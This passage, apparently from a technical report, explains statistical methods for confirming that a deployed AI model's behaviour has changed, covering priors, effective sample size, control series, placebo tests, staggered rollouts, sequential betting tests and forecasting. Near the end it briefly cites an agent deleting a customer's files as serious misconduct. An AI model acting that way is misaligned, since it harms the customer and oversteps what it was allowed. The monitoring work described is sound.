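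Priors from a single provider's history are usually imprecise. If two of its last ten releases shifted the behaviour in question, the best estimate of the prior is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 56%. An alarm in the next release week would then have a 29% to 95% chance of being real, depending on the prior. The history also includes only the shifts that someone noticed, so the estimate tends to be too low. I would report the result for several priors, not only for the best estimate.

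The investigator has to choose the prior without looking at the drop in scores. A busy release log nearly always has an entry close to any given date, so someone who sees the drop, finds a nearby entry and then assigns that week a high prior has counted the drop as evidence twice.

Priors also become outdated when providers change their release practices. Suppose a provider used to make six large releases a year, each with a 20% chance of shifting some behaviour, and now ships a small update every week. If the expected number of shifts per year stays the same, the chance per release falls to 2.3%, and an alarm in a release week is real only 27% of the time instead of 80%. Stricter testing before release could lower the hazard rate further, while more frequent changes to safety filters could raise it. Launch dates alone are an incomplete guide to when a model changed. OpenAI notes in the Astra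 system card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. An investigator should estimate the hazard rate from the provider's recent practice and recalculate it when that practice changes.

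## When there are few independent series

Suppose a tester runs ten benchmarks of 500 tasks each before and after a suspected release, and nine of the ten scores fall. With 10,000 results, the tester can be nearly certain that the drop is not due to chance. But every benchmark tested the same model on the same serving stack, probably with the same harness and perhaps the same grader, and a fault in any of these could lower most of the scores together. The nine falls may well have a single cause, and they are weak evidence about other releases or models.

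| Claim | What the tester has to count | Count in this example |
|---|---|---|
| This system's scores fell | Tasks | 5,000 |
| Releases of this kind lower scores | Separate releases | 1 |
| Frontier models as a group have got worse | Separately built and served systems | 1 |

More runs can't make up for a lack of systems. Suppose the true change varies between systems with a standard deviation τ, and the test measures each system's change with a standard error *s*. The average over J independent systems then estimates the average change for all such systems with

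SE = √((τ² + s²)/J)

Assuming τ is 3 points and *s* is 1 point, a single system gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Running ten times as many tasks on that system would reduce the error only to 3.0, while adding nine more systems would reduce it to 1.0.

Repeated runs also cannot make up for a lack of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, where the standard error is 7.3 points. Treating all 400 results as independent would give 2.5 points.

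### Effective sample size

An average of correlated scores is less precise than an average of the same number of independent ones. According to *Effective sample size*, a page in the manual for the statistics program Stan, the error of the average is proportional to 1/√n_eff, where n_eff is the effective sample size. The formula for n_eff is different for several series measured at the same time than for one series measured repeatedly.

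Take *k* series with equal variance σ², in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, a share ρ of each series' variance is common to all of them, and the remaining 1 − ρ is its own. Averaging reduces only the second part:

Var(average) = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 are therefore worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here.

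For a single series of *n* scores, suppose a fraction φ of each day's deviation carries over to the next day, so that scores *t* days apart have a correlation of φᵗ. Then, for a long enough series,

n_eff ≈ n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

Thirty daily scores with a day-to-day correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as ten independent scores (10.5 by the exact sum). Zwiers and von Storch (1993) addressed this kind of correlation in single series in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) connects this to the problem of many weather stations recording the same weather.

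Ten benchmarks scored daily for thirty days produce 300 scores. If both corrections apply, and the correlation between benchmarks fades over time at the same rate as each benchmark's correlation with its own past scores, those 300 scores carry about as much information as 14 independent ones.

Both formulas assume that nothing changed during the period. The first also assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, and a weekly rhythm would violate the second formula's assumptions. Even with 30 scores, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The 30 scores could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from 3 to 20 independent ones.

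### How closely benchmarks move together

The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption, but published comparisons of models make it plausible. Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard in *BenchScope* and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for 75.6% of the variance. Six equally correlated benchmarks would produce that share at a correlation of 0.71. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports median rank correlations of 0.73 for its positive measures and 0.80 for its negative ones, although a financial benchmark had a correlation of −0.57.

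The correlation also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one dimension explained 90% of the variance of five benchmarks across 19 models, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard knowledge test was only 0.04. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) needed eight dimensions to explain 90% of the variance in a collection of 114 benchmarks. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), many leaderboards naively assume that benchmarks are uncorrelated.

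All these correlations compare different models, but a tester looking for a behaviour shift follows one system over time. Newer models tend to score higher on nearly everything, so *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusts for release date. Model size has a similar effect. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between a mathematics test and a reasoning test across all their models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188.

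In a system that hasn't changed, much of the week-to-week variation comes from chance in individual answers, which is independent across benchmarks. The correlation between different benchmarks' weekly scores may therefore be close to zero, and ten benchmarks may count as nearly ten independent series for deciding whether the scores moved. They still count as little more than one for deciding whether the cause would affect other systems. A tester can estimate the weekly correlation from the record before the suspected change, but shouldn't take it from a leaderboard.

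### Difference-in-differences

A control series is a comparable series that the suspected change should not have affected. The simplest way to use one is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the average change in the controls from the change in the suspected system:

effect = (Y₁,after − Y₁,before) − average of (Yⱼ,after − Yⱼ,before) over the controls *j*

The systems can start at different scores, because the method assumes only that, without the suspected change, the system's average score would have moved as much as the controls' did. If a new grader takes two points off every system's score, those two points cancel out.

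In an invented example, the suspected system's score falls by 4 points and the four controls' scores fall by half a point on average, so the estimated effect is a fall of 3.5 points.

| System (assumed values) | Change in score | Change minus the average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected system | −4 | −3.5 |
| Control A | +1 | +2.75 |
| Control B | −1 | +0.25 |
| Control C | 0 | +1.5 |
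| Control D | −2 | −1.0 |

Standard software can make such a result look far too certain. It estimates the noise in the suspected group from differences between the group's members, and there are no such differences when the group has only one member. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated comparisons of one treated unit with 100 controls when the treatment had no effect. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%.

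### Placebo tests and the shortage of controls

A placebo test avoids this problem by repeating the calculation with each control in the suspected system's place. If nothing special happened to the suspected system, its result should be no more extreme than the others. The p-value is the share of all systems, including the suspected one, whose result is at least as extreme as the suspected system's. In the example, no control reaches 3.5 points in either direction, so the p-value is 1/5, or 0.2.

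With N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). Four controls can never give less than 0.2, and a fall of 40 points would have given the same result as a fall of 4. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls. (Alvarez and colleagues ask for 20; with 19, the p-value can equal 0.05 but not go below it.)

Investigators who can't find more controls need further assumptions. If they assume that all five changes in the example came from the same normal distribution, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09. They could instead calculate the gap between the suspected system and the average control for each of the previous 52 weeks, and check whether this week's gap is larger than all of them. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/53, or about 0.02, but only if the gap was stable and one week's gap does not predict the next. Alvarez and colleagues describe this as a choice between assuming that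 the systems resemble one another and assuming that the past resembles the present.

The test also requires the investigator to have chosen the suspected system for a reason other than its score. Someone who watches five systems and investigates the one whose score fell most will always find that it ranks first.

Monitoring rates vary more by chance in services with little traffic, so a low-traffic suspected service will often look extreme among high-traffic controls even if its model has not changed. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that tests of this kind perform poorly when the affected groups are systematically larger or smaller than average.

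### Synthetic control

A mixture of systems sometimes resembles the suspected one when no single system does. A synthetic control is a weighted average of the available controls, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The investigator chooses the weights that best reproduce the suspected system's earlier record, then compares its later scores with those of the same mixture. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates this with West Germany's economy after reunification in 1990. The best match was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands.

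The placebo test for this method accounts for the quality of the match. For each system, the investigator divides the typical gap after the suspected date by the typical gap before it, and ranks these ratios. The smallest possible p-value is the same as before, so a better mixture doesn't reduce the number of controls needed.

Synthetic control relies on movements that the series share, such as a recession that affects several countries. Evaluation scores of unchanged systems have few such movements. If they vary mainly by chance, weights fitted to 12 weekly scores will mostly match noise, and Abadie warns that this risk grows with noisy outcomes, short records and many candidates. A simple average of the controls would usually be safer for evaluation scores. The method is better suited to monitoring rates with a long record and shared ups and downs, such as those caused by working weeks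 and holidays. Investigators can also publish the weights before they look at the later data, which prevents them from choosing a mixture that gives the result they want.

### Which series can serve as controls

A good control shares some parts with the suspected system but not the part under suspicion. Different controls therefore help with different questions.

| Control series | What it shares with the suspected system | Where to look if only the suspected system falls |
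|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model that the tester hosts | Tasks, harness and grader | Anything on the provider's side |
| Another developer's model | Tasks, harness, grader and public news | Anything on this provider's side |
| Pinned older version from the same provider | Tasks, harness, grader and much of the serving stack | The newer version |
| Same model on another hosting platform | Tasks, harness, grader and normally the weights | The serving stack and routing |
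| Same model through the API instead of the product | Weights and much of the serving stack | The product's harness |

The API would have been a valid control for Claude Code in spring 2026, because Anthropic found that the three changes had not affected the API. Other hosting platforms would have been useful controls in 2025, because two of Anthropic's three faults did not affect them and the third, misrouting, affected them at much lower rates.

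If a fault lies in a part that the tested model and the control share, the control's score falls too, and the difference between them does not reveal the fault. The length limit in Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at the same time. A tester who used one of these models as a control for another would have subtracted much of the effect. A tester who counted three independent declines would have mistaken the prompt edit for a broad decline in Anthropic's models. The raw changes are therefore worth reporting alongside the difference.

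Controls can also fail because the suspected change affects them indirectly. If users leave a faulty system for a rival and overload the rival's servers, both systems get worse, and the comparison underestimates the fault. Abadie makes the same point about Austria and Switzerland, whose growth may have suffered from German reunification. News coverage can distort complaint counts in either direction. An article about one model's decline may prompt its users to report faults they would have ignored, which exaggerates the difference between models. Or it may make users of every chatbot more critical, which hides the difference.

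The controls most similar to the model under study are often the most exposed to the same fault. Pinned versions from the same provider share hardware with that model. Another developer's model doesn't, but its developer changes it on different dates. The investigator should drop controls with a known release or outage in the period, and should decide which to drop before seeing how their scores changed.

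### The case for pooling, and its limits

A hierarchical model analyses several systems together. It treats each measured change dⱼ as a noisy measurement of a true change θⱼ, and treats the true changes as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. When all systems have the same standard error *s*, the estimate for one system is

estimated θⱼ = μ + (dⱼ − μ) × τ²/(τ² + s²)

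A hierarchical model pulls each result towards the group average, and pulls harder when the measurements are noisy. An extreme score from a small test is often partly luck, so this usually reduces the average error across systems. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates a comparison of two models on three sets of questions. An ordinary resampling method produced an interval from −5.9 to +1.0 points and missed a real difference between the models. A hierarchical model found the difference by reducing the influence of noise in the smallest set.

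Pooling can also help separate causes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) combines nine benchmarks because each one covers too few harnesses to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Models and harnesses that appear in several benchmarks make it possible to partly separate the two effects. The paper warns that the statistical model's prior assumptions can produce estimates even for comparisons that the data don't connect.

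The same objection applies to τ when there are only a few systems. With four independent systems, even if the investigator knew each true change exactly, the 95% interval for τ would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. The investigator's assumption about how much systems differ then largely determines the result. Suppose the system in the earlier example has a standard error of 1.53 points and μ is the controls' average of −0.5. If τ is 1 point, the estimated fall is 1.5 points, but if τ is 4 points, it is 3.6.

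Four models from one developer may share training data, a serving stack and a harness. They probably differ less from one another than from other developers' models, so a τ estimated from them would be too small for frontier models as a group. A normal distribution also fits poorly when most systems stay the same and one develops a serious fault, because it pulls the estimate of that fault towards zero. Pooling is a reasonable way to stabilise noisy estimates for similar systems, but with only a few systems the investigator should also report the unpooled estimates and repeat the analysis with several values of τ.

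### Staggered rollouts and random assignment

When a provider releases a change to everyone at once, there is only one before-and-after comparison, and anything else that happened that day could also explain a difference in scores. A staggered rollout allows a comparison at each update date. If scores fall on Monday in the first group of servers and on Thursday in the second, each just after its own update, a new grader or a news story is an unlikely cause.

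Staggering also increases the number of possible arrangements, which lowers the smallest possible p-value. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) describes a test that reassigns the labels "early", "late" and "untreated" among the units and recalculates the effect each time. The figures below are for six server groups, assuming that the investigator specified the direction of the change in advance and that no two arrangements give the same effect.

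| Design with six server groups | Possible arrangements | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One group gets the update | 6 | 0.17 |
| Three groups get it on the same day | 20 | 0.05 |
| Two get it early, two late and two not at all | 90 | 0.01 |

*Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) found that a test of this type worked well with as few as three affected and three unaffected groups if each group was large.

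These p-values are most trustworthy when the provider assigns the groups at random. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) explains that the false-alarm rate is then correct for any number of units, because the investigator knows how likely each arrangement was. Engineers normally have priorities other than randomization. Anthropic deploys to small "canary" groups first. If a company picks such groups because they are easy to monitor or carry little traffic, they may differ from the rest in ways that affect the scores.

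Randomly assigning accounts would be stronger still. A provider could keep a random 1% of accounts on the old version for a month, which would give it thousands of controls that use the same harness and grader and cover the same dates and news events. It should assign whole accounts rather than single requests, because requests in one conversation depend on one another. The experiment would measure the effect of only one release on one provider's users, so a claim about releases in general would need a series of such experiments.

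Outside testers can randomise their own tests, even though they can't assign a provider's users to different versions. A tester with access to the same model on two hosting platforms can randomly choose which platform gets each task and at what hour, so that differences in difficulty or time of day don't systematically favour one platform. Providers could help by publishing the dates on which each platform or region received a change. Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts for Claude Code changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. If outside testers knew when each group received a change, they could use those rollouts as natural experiments.

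## Confirming a suspected change

An alarm from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is a reason to look further but weak grounds for announcing that a model has changed. In confirmation-based detection, the investigator treats the alarm as a suspicion and accepts that the model has changed only when evidence beyond the data that triggered the alarm supports it.

### What each kind of evidence rules out

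The table runs from the weakest form of confirmation to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence: later runs also score low | One unlucky run | An unlucky baseline, or a new grader |
| Fresh test data: the drop appears on tasks that played no part in finding it | Chance, even after a long search | A change in the grader, prompts or test software |
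| Rerun of the old version: it still gets its old score today | A change in the test | Any of the differences between the two versions |
| Unaffected control: comparable systems keep their scores over the same dates | Causes that all the systems share | Another change to the suspected system at about the same time |
| Reproduced cause: switching the suspected change on and off moves the score | Coincidence with another change | A different or larger cause in real use |
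| Recovery after rollback: results in real use return to normal | Most doubt about the effect on users | Another fix released on the same day, or a low stretch that was ending anyway |

Stronger forms of confirmation, such as a rollback, don't replace the weaker ones. If chance alone produced a very bad week, results will on average return to normal the next week whatever the provider does, so a rollback will usually seem to work. A provider can guard against this by first rolling back a random half of its servers. If only that half recovers, chance is a poor explanation.

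Reproducing a cause also requires enough trials to measure its effect. Anthropic tested Claude Code's April 2026 length limit this way but gave no sample size.

### Why the first signal cannot confirm itself

Suppose a dashboard tracks 20 independent metrics of a system that hasn't changed, and each before-and-after difference has a standard error of 1.5 points. The largest fall among the 20 will average 2.8 points. An investigator who picks that metric and reanalyses the same scores will find the same fall, because the scores still contain the chance error that made the metric stand out. New answers on that metric would on average show no fall.

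Selection also exaggerates real changes. If the true fall is 1.5 points and the investigator follows up only measured falls of at least 1.96 standard errors, those falls will average 3.7 points. A confirmation test planned around the first estimate will therefore often be too small.

Some apparent confirmations reuse the old data without anyone noticing. For example, a tracker's 30-day average may be low today and still low a week later, but the two averages share 23 of their 30 days.

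If the investigator picked the earlier period for its high scores, new runs of the current model test only half of the comparison. The earlier period also needs fresh data, either from archived results that nobody has searched or from the old version if it is still available.

### The price of waiting for a second alarm

The simplest confirmation rule accepts a change once a weekly test has raised an alarm *k* weeks in a row. If every week has the same independent probability *p* of an alarm, the average wait for such a run is

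E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1)/p = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ

with E(0) = 0. To get *k* alarms in a row, the tester must first get k − 1 and then wait one more week. With probability *p* that week completes the run, and otherwise the count starts again from zero.

The following figures assume a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power each week.

| Alarms in a row required | Average weeks to a false alarm | Average weeks to detect a real change |
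|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 4.8 |

Requiring a second alarm in a row makes false alarms 21 times rarer and adds about a week and a half of delay. A tester could get the same false-alarm rate from a single week's alarm by setting a stricter threshold. If scores are normally distributed and the test is one-sided, detection would then take 2.7 weeks on average, almost the same as with two alarms in a row. Matching the false-alarm rate of three alarms in a row this way would take 8.5 weeks, so requiring three alarms is better at that rate.

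The delay is much longer for small changes. In the earlier weekly example, a fall from 80% to 77% set off the alarm only 22% of the time. At that rate, it takes 25 weeks on average to get two alarms in a row and 119 weeks to get three.

The formula fails if the weeks are correlated. Suppose alarms still occur in 5% of weeks when nothing has changed, but one false alarm raises the chance of another the next week to 30%. The average wait for a false confirmation then drops from 420 weeks to about 93 under the two-alarm rule, and from 8,420 to about 316 under the three-alarm rule.

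Comparing every week's score with the same baseline has a similar effect, even when the weekly scores are independent. If the baseline happens to be one weekly standard error too high, each week's chance of a false alarm is 26% instead of 5%, and two false alarms in a row occur after about 19 weeks on average. Measuring the baseline again is then a better remedy than waiting for a third or fourth alarm.

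A rule that requires a drop to persist also misses short faults. The length limit in Claude Code lasted four days, so at most one weekly run could have fallen within it, and a two-week rule would have missed it however large the drop. A daily test with the same power and a two-day rule would catch a four-day fault about 90% of the time, but it would need seven times as many runs and would raise a false alarm every 420 days instead of every 420 weeks.

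### How economists date recessions

Economists have used this kind of confirmation for decades. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, decides the months in which each US recession began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee consults six monthly measures, including employment, income and industrial production, and has no fixed rule for weighting them.

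The committee has no fixed timetable either. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, it waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions to its dates, which has meant long waits.

| Last month before the recession | Months until the announcement | Last month of the recession | Months until the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | 12 |
| July 1981 | 6 | November 1982 | 8 |
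| July 1990 | 9 | March 1991 | 21 |
| March 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | 20 |
| December 2007 | 12 | June 2009 | 15 |
| February 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | 15 |

The committee took an average of 7.3 months to announce the start of a recession and 15.2 months to announce the end. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when it announced that they had begun. Ends may take longer partly because the committee has to judge whether the recovery is strong enough for a further decline to count as a new recession. Someone investigating an AI system has a similar problem when a fault seems to disappear and then returns.

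By waiting, the committee has avoided having to change any date since it was created in 1978. This record is limited evidence that the dates are right, because there is no independent list of correct dates to check them against.

The committee also allows strong evidence of one kind to offset weak evidence of another. The 2020 downturn lasted only two months, but it was so deep and widespread that the committee still called it a recession. A rule for AI systems could require two alarms in a row for an ordinary drop in scores, but only one for a very large drop on several unrelated tests.

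Formal rules can be faster than a committee. Chauvet and Piger (2005), in *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods*, rebuilt the data on employment, production, sales and income as they stood at the time, before later revisions, and tested how well two rules would have found the turning points. One rule uses a statistical model to estimate the probability of a recession in each month, and declares a recession once that probability has stayed above 80% for three months in a row. It then dates the start to the month in which the probability first rose above 50%, so the three-month wait delays the announcement without shifting the estimated date. An investigator of an AI system can likewise set a strict standard for whether a change happened, then use all the data to estimate when it happened.

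The three-month rule also involves a delay. Chauvet and Piger still publish the model's estimates in *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities*, and on 3 August 2026 the latest figure was 0.6%, for June. With the same publication lag, if a recession began in July, the rule could not declare it before early November. However, *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, which also used data as first released, found that waiting for one more month of the indicators lowered the risk of a wrong call.

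AI testers should rarely need to wait as long as the NBER does. Economists have only one economy to study and can't rerun last year's, whereas testers can often repeat a test, add fresh tasks or compare systems.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate below a stated level however often the tester looks, so false alarms don't build up with weekly testing. Many of these tests work like the betting audit described earlier, in which the tester reports a change if a notional stake of 1 grows to 20.

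Here is a simple version. Suppose a system is known to answer 80% of questions correctly, and the tester bets that its accuracy has dropped to 70%. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. If nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is

0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1

so the bet is fair and the expected stake stays at 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 can't exceed 1 in 20, because otherwise a tester who stopped there would have an expected stake above 1. This result is known as Ville's inequality.

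If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 110 answers on average. An ordinary one-sided test with 80% power needs about the same number, but the tester has to fix that number in advance. The betting test does much worse if the tester bets on the wrong size of change. For example, if accuracy has fallen only to 77%, the stake shrinks in the long run and the test may never detect the fall. Testers can reduce this risk by splitting the stake among bets on several sizes, or by using earlier answers to decide how to bet on the next one.

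Richter and colleagues use the second approach. When they compared models with themselves, using different random seeds, their audit raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs, even after 4,000 samples. The audit needs answers from both the certified version and the current one, so a regulator would have to save the certified version's answers or keep access to that version.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. It is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a stated probability, such as 95%, that all of them contain the true value. Because they must all be right at once, these intervals are wider than ordinary ones. With one standard method for normally distributed data, they extend at least 3.0 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as much data.

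*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference (2026)* makes the related criticism that betting tests often lose a lot of power when the tester has a fixed maximum sample size. It proposes predicting, at each look at the data, the result of the test planned for the full sample. This suits a tester who knows the investigation will end after, say, 20 weeks.

Human labels are often the main cost of confirming a change. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents SOLD, a method that combines a few human labels with cheap assessments from a language model. SOLD decides whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it, or left it within a tolerance. It runs four betting tests at once. For a 5% error rate, the stake in each test must reach 40 instead of 20, because a wrong decision can come from rejecting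 either of two true hypotheses. A decision that accuracy stayed within the tolerance is a positive finding that any change was small, which is much stronger than failing to find a change.

SOLD needed fewer labels than the other methods in simulations and on two real datasets. A common alternative rarely labels questions the language model is confident about, and it needed more labels as the language model's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. With this method, a surprising answer to a rarely chosen question gets so much weight that the tester could lose the whole stake, so the tester has to keep every bet small.

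When the date of a change is unknown, the stake may have shrunk too far by then to reveal the change quickly. In the 80% example, it typically falls below 1% of its starting value after 200 answers from an unchanged system, and it would take a long time to recover after a later change. The monitoring-by-betting method of Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, therefore starts a new game with a stake of 1 at every observation and adds up the stakes. At each step, the method fixes what to look for before the next observation arrives, so it can use earlier observations to identify what has changed without an unfair advantage from hindsight.

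The researchers tested it on clinical notes drafted by an AI system, using records from 60 days before and after a known model update. Methods that learned what to look for detected the update faster than methods with a fixed measure. The version that described the change in words found that clinicians less often had to restructure the new drafts or remove unnecessary material. Many rheumatologists separately reported the same improvements. Their reports are better confirmation than another alarm from the same notes. The researchers warn that such descriptions may identify something that only accompanies the real cause.

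For this kind of monitor, an alarm threshold of 20 guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least about 20 observations. With 200 answers a week, matching the 420 weeks of the two-alarm rule would require a threshold of 84,000. Because a winning stake grows exponentially, it would still reach that threshold in roughly 400 answers, or two weeks, in the example of a fall to 70%.

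The average wait for a false alarm is also little guide to when one will come. If a monitor has an equal chance of raising its first false alarm in week 1 or week 839, its average wait is 420 weeks. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models (2026)* treats a guarantee on the average as a different problem from controlling false alarms over any chosen period. Anyone who reports a monitor's false-alarm rate should therefore state whether it refers to the average wait or to false alarms over a chosen period.

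Investigators can also run these tests on archived scores by entering them in their original order, as long as the betting rule is chosen before anyone involved in choosing it has seen the scores. But none of the tests can distinguish a worse model from a stricter grader, since both make the stake grow.

### What outsiders can confirm

Outsiders can check whether a suspected change persists, test with fresh tasks and compare control systems without the provider's help. Other confirmation depends on what the provider discloses. *Silent Updates* scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, and seven hosting platforms, based on their public documents and standard API access.

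| What the company does | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes a changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a version name that users can pin | 5 |
| Describes behaviour changes in existing versions | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both) |
| Has terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| Lists which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
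| Names the exact version it evaluated for safety | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |

The changelogs cover launches and prices better than they cover changes in behaviour, so the absence of an entry is weak evidence that nothing changed. A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes, as "deepseek-chat" did across ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but doesn't say which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", produced them. None of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses.

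These gaps matter most for rerunning an old version, though another platform sometimes still has it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock platform listed it until 10 September. A rerun there is an imperfect substitute because platforms may use different filters or numerical precision. The hosting company Replicate is a better option because it keeps old versions available and identifies each by a content hash, a code calculated from the files themselves. A tester who recorded the hash can later check that the files are identical.

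Contracts can also restrict testing. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, and five other companies prohibit using their services to build competing products, a restriction they could interpret to cover some tests. The paper recommends legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

It also proposes that providers log every change to system prompts, safety filters, routing, tools and computing budgets within a fixed period. Investigators could then test dates that were not picked by looking at the scores, though the log would not show that a change had affected quality.

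One person assigned the scores and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each one, so another rater might score some close cases differently. The scores also measure only what companies disclose. A company with a low score may keep excellent internal records and could use them to confirm a change that outsiders can't confirm.

### Acting before the finding is accepted

The main objection to confirmation rules is that users suffer while the investigator waits. Requiring two alarms in a row keeps a faulty system in use for about a week and a half longer on average, and requiring three adds three and a half weeks. Such a delay is hard to defend if the system is giving people dangerous medical advice.

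A provider can take precautions before it accepts a finding that its model has changed. Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including running an audit, adding human review, switching to a fallback system and suspending one feature. None of them requires certainty about the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o well before it published a full explanation.

The reasonable response can depend on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the prior probability of a change in a quiet week is 1%, any change happened before the first alarm, and the weeks are independent.

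| Alarms in a row | Probability of a real change | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | Save the outputs, rerun the test and pause further rollout |
| 2 | 72% | Roll back if that is cheap, and tell users about a suspected fault |
| 3 | 98% | Accept that the scores have fallen, and look for the cause |

A 14% probability that the suspected fault is real may be enough to justify an immediate rollback if the fault could cause severe harm and rolling back is easy, but 72% may be too low if the rollback would restore a known security flaw. One verified case of serious misconduct, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, justifies a response whether or not the rate of misconduct has risen.

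A precautionary rollback after the first alarm also hinders the investigation, because it ends the period in which later runs could have shown that the change persisted. Before rolling back, the provider should therefore save the outputs and logs and keep a private copy of the suspected version with its harness and settings. Its engineers can then run both versions on new tasks while users are back on the old one.

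## Identifying a past change and forecasting the next

After a provider confirms that its model got worse in March, customers will want to know whether it will happen again. The evidence of that decline may be of little help in predicting another, because it relies on scores from before and after the change, and no scores exist yet for the period being forecast.

### Three probabilities from one record

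Economic series often behave differently in a crisis or a downturn than in normal times, as Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, explains. In his model, an unobserved state sₜ switches between regimes with fixed probabilities, and each score yₜ comes from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state. The same record then gives three kinds of probability that a system is degraded:

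- The smoothed probability concerns a past date and uses all the data, including later scores.
- The current probability concerns today and uses the scores so far.
- The forecast probability concerns a future date and also uses only the scores so far.

*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* gives the formulas. A new score updates the current probability by Bayes's law:

P(sₜ = j | data to t) = P(sₜ = j | data to t − 1) × f(yₜ | sₜ = j) / f(yₜ | data to t − 1)

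where f is the probability density of the score. The forecast for next month then uses the chances of staying degraded and of becoming degraded.

In an invented example, a degraded system has a 0.30 chance of recovering each month, and a normal system has a 0.05 chance of becoming degraded. In the long run the system is degraded 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 14%, of the time, and the investigator starts from that figure. March's score is 3 times as probable if the system is degraded as if it is normal, and April's is 135 times as probable. (With pass rates of 58% and 54% in the two states and 1,400 runs a month, scores of about 55.5% and 53.8% would give roughly these ratios.)

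| Question | Data used | Probability that the system is degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Was it degraded in March? | To March | 33% |
| Was it degraded in March? | To April | 86% |
| Is it degraded now, in April? | To April | 98% |
| Will it be degraded in May? | To April | 69% |
| Will it be degraded in October? | To April | 21% |

April's score makes a fault in March much more probable, because a system that is degraded one month has usually been degraded the month before. For May, the calculation is 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.69. For *h* months ahead, it is

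P(degraded in h months) = 0.14 + (0.98 − 0.14) × 0.65ʰ

where 0.65 is 1 − 0.30 − 0.05. By October the forecast has come close to the long-run average. If the investigator were completely certain that the system is degraded today, the October figure would still be 21%. If the system were certainly normal today, it would be 13%. More tests in April can therefore do little to improve a forecast for October.

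Later evidence can change the assessment of an earlier model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data until late October 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### Why a few past changes give weak forecasts

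The example takes the monthly chances of 0.30 and 0.05 as known, but an investigator would have to estimate them from past faults. Suppose the record contains seven degraded months, two of which ended in recovery. The best estimate of the recovery chance is 29%, but the 95% interval runs from 4% to 71%. Across that interval, the October forecast falls from 81% to 7%, with the other assumptions unchanged.

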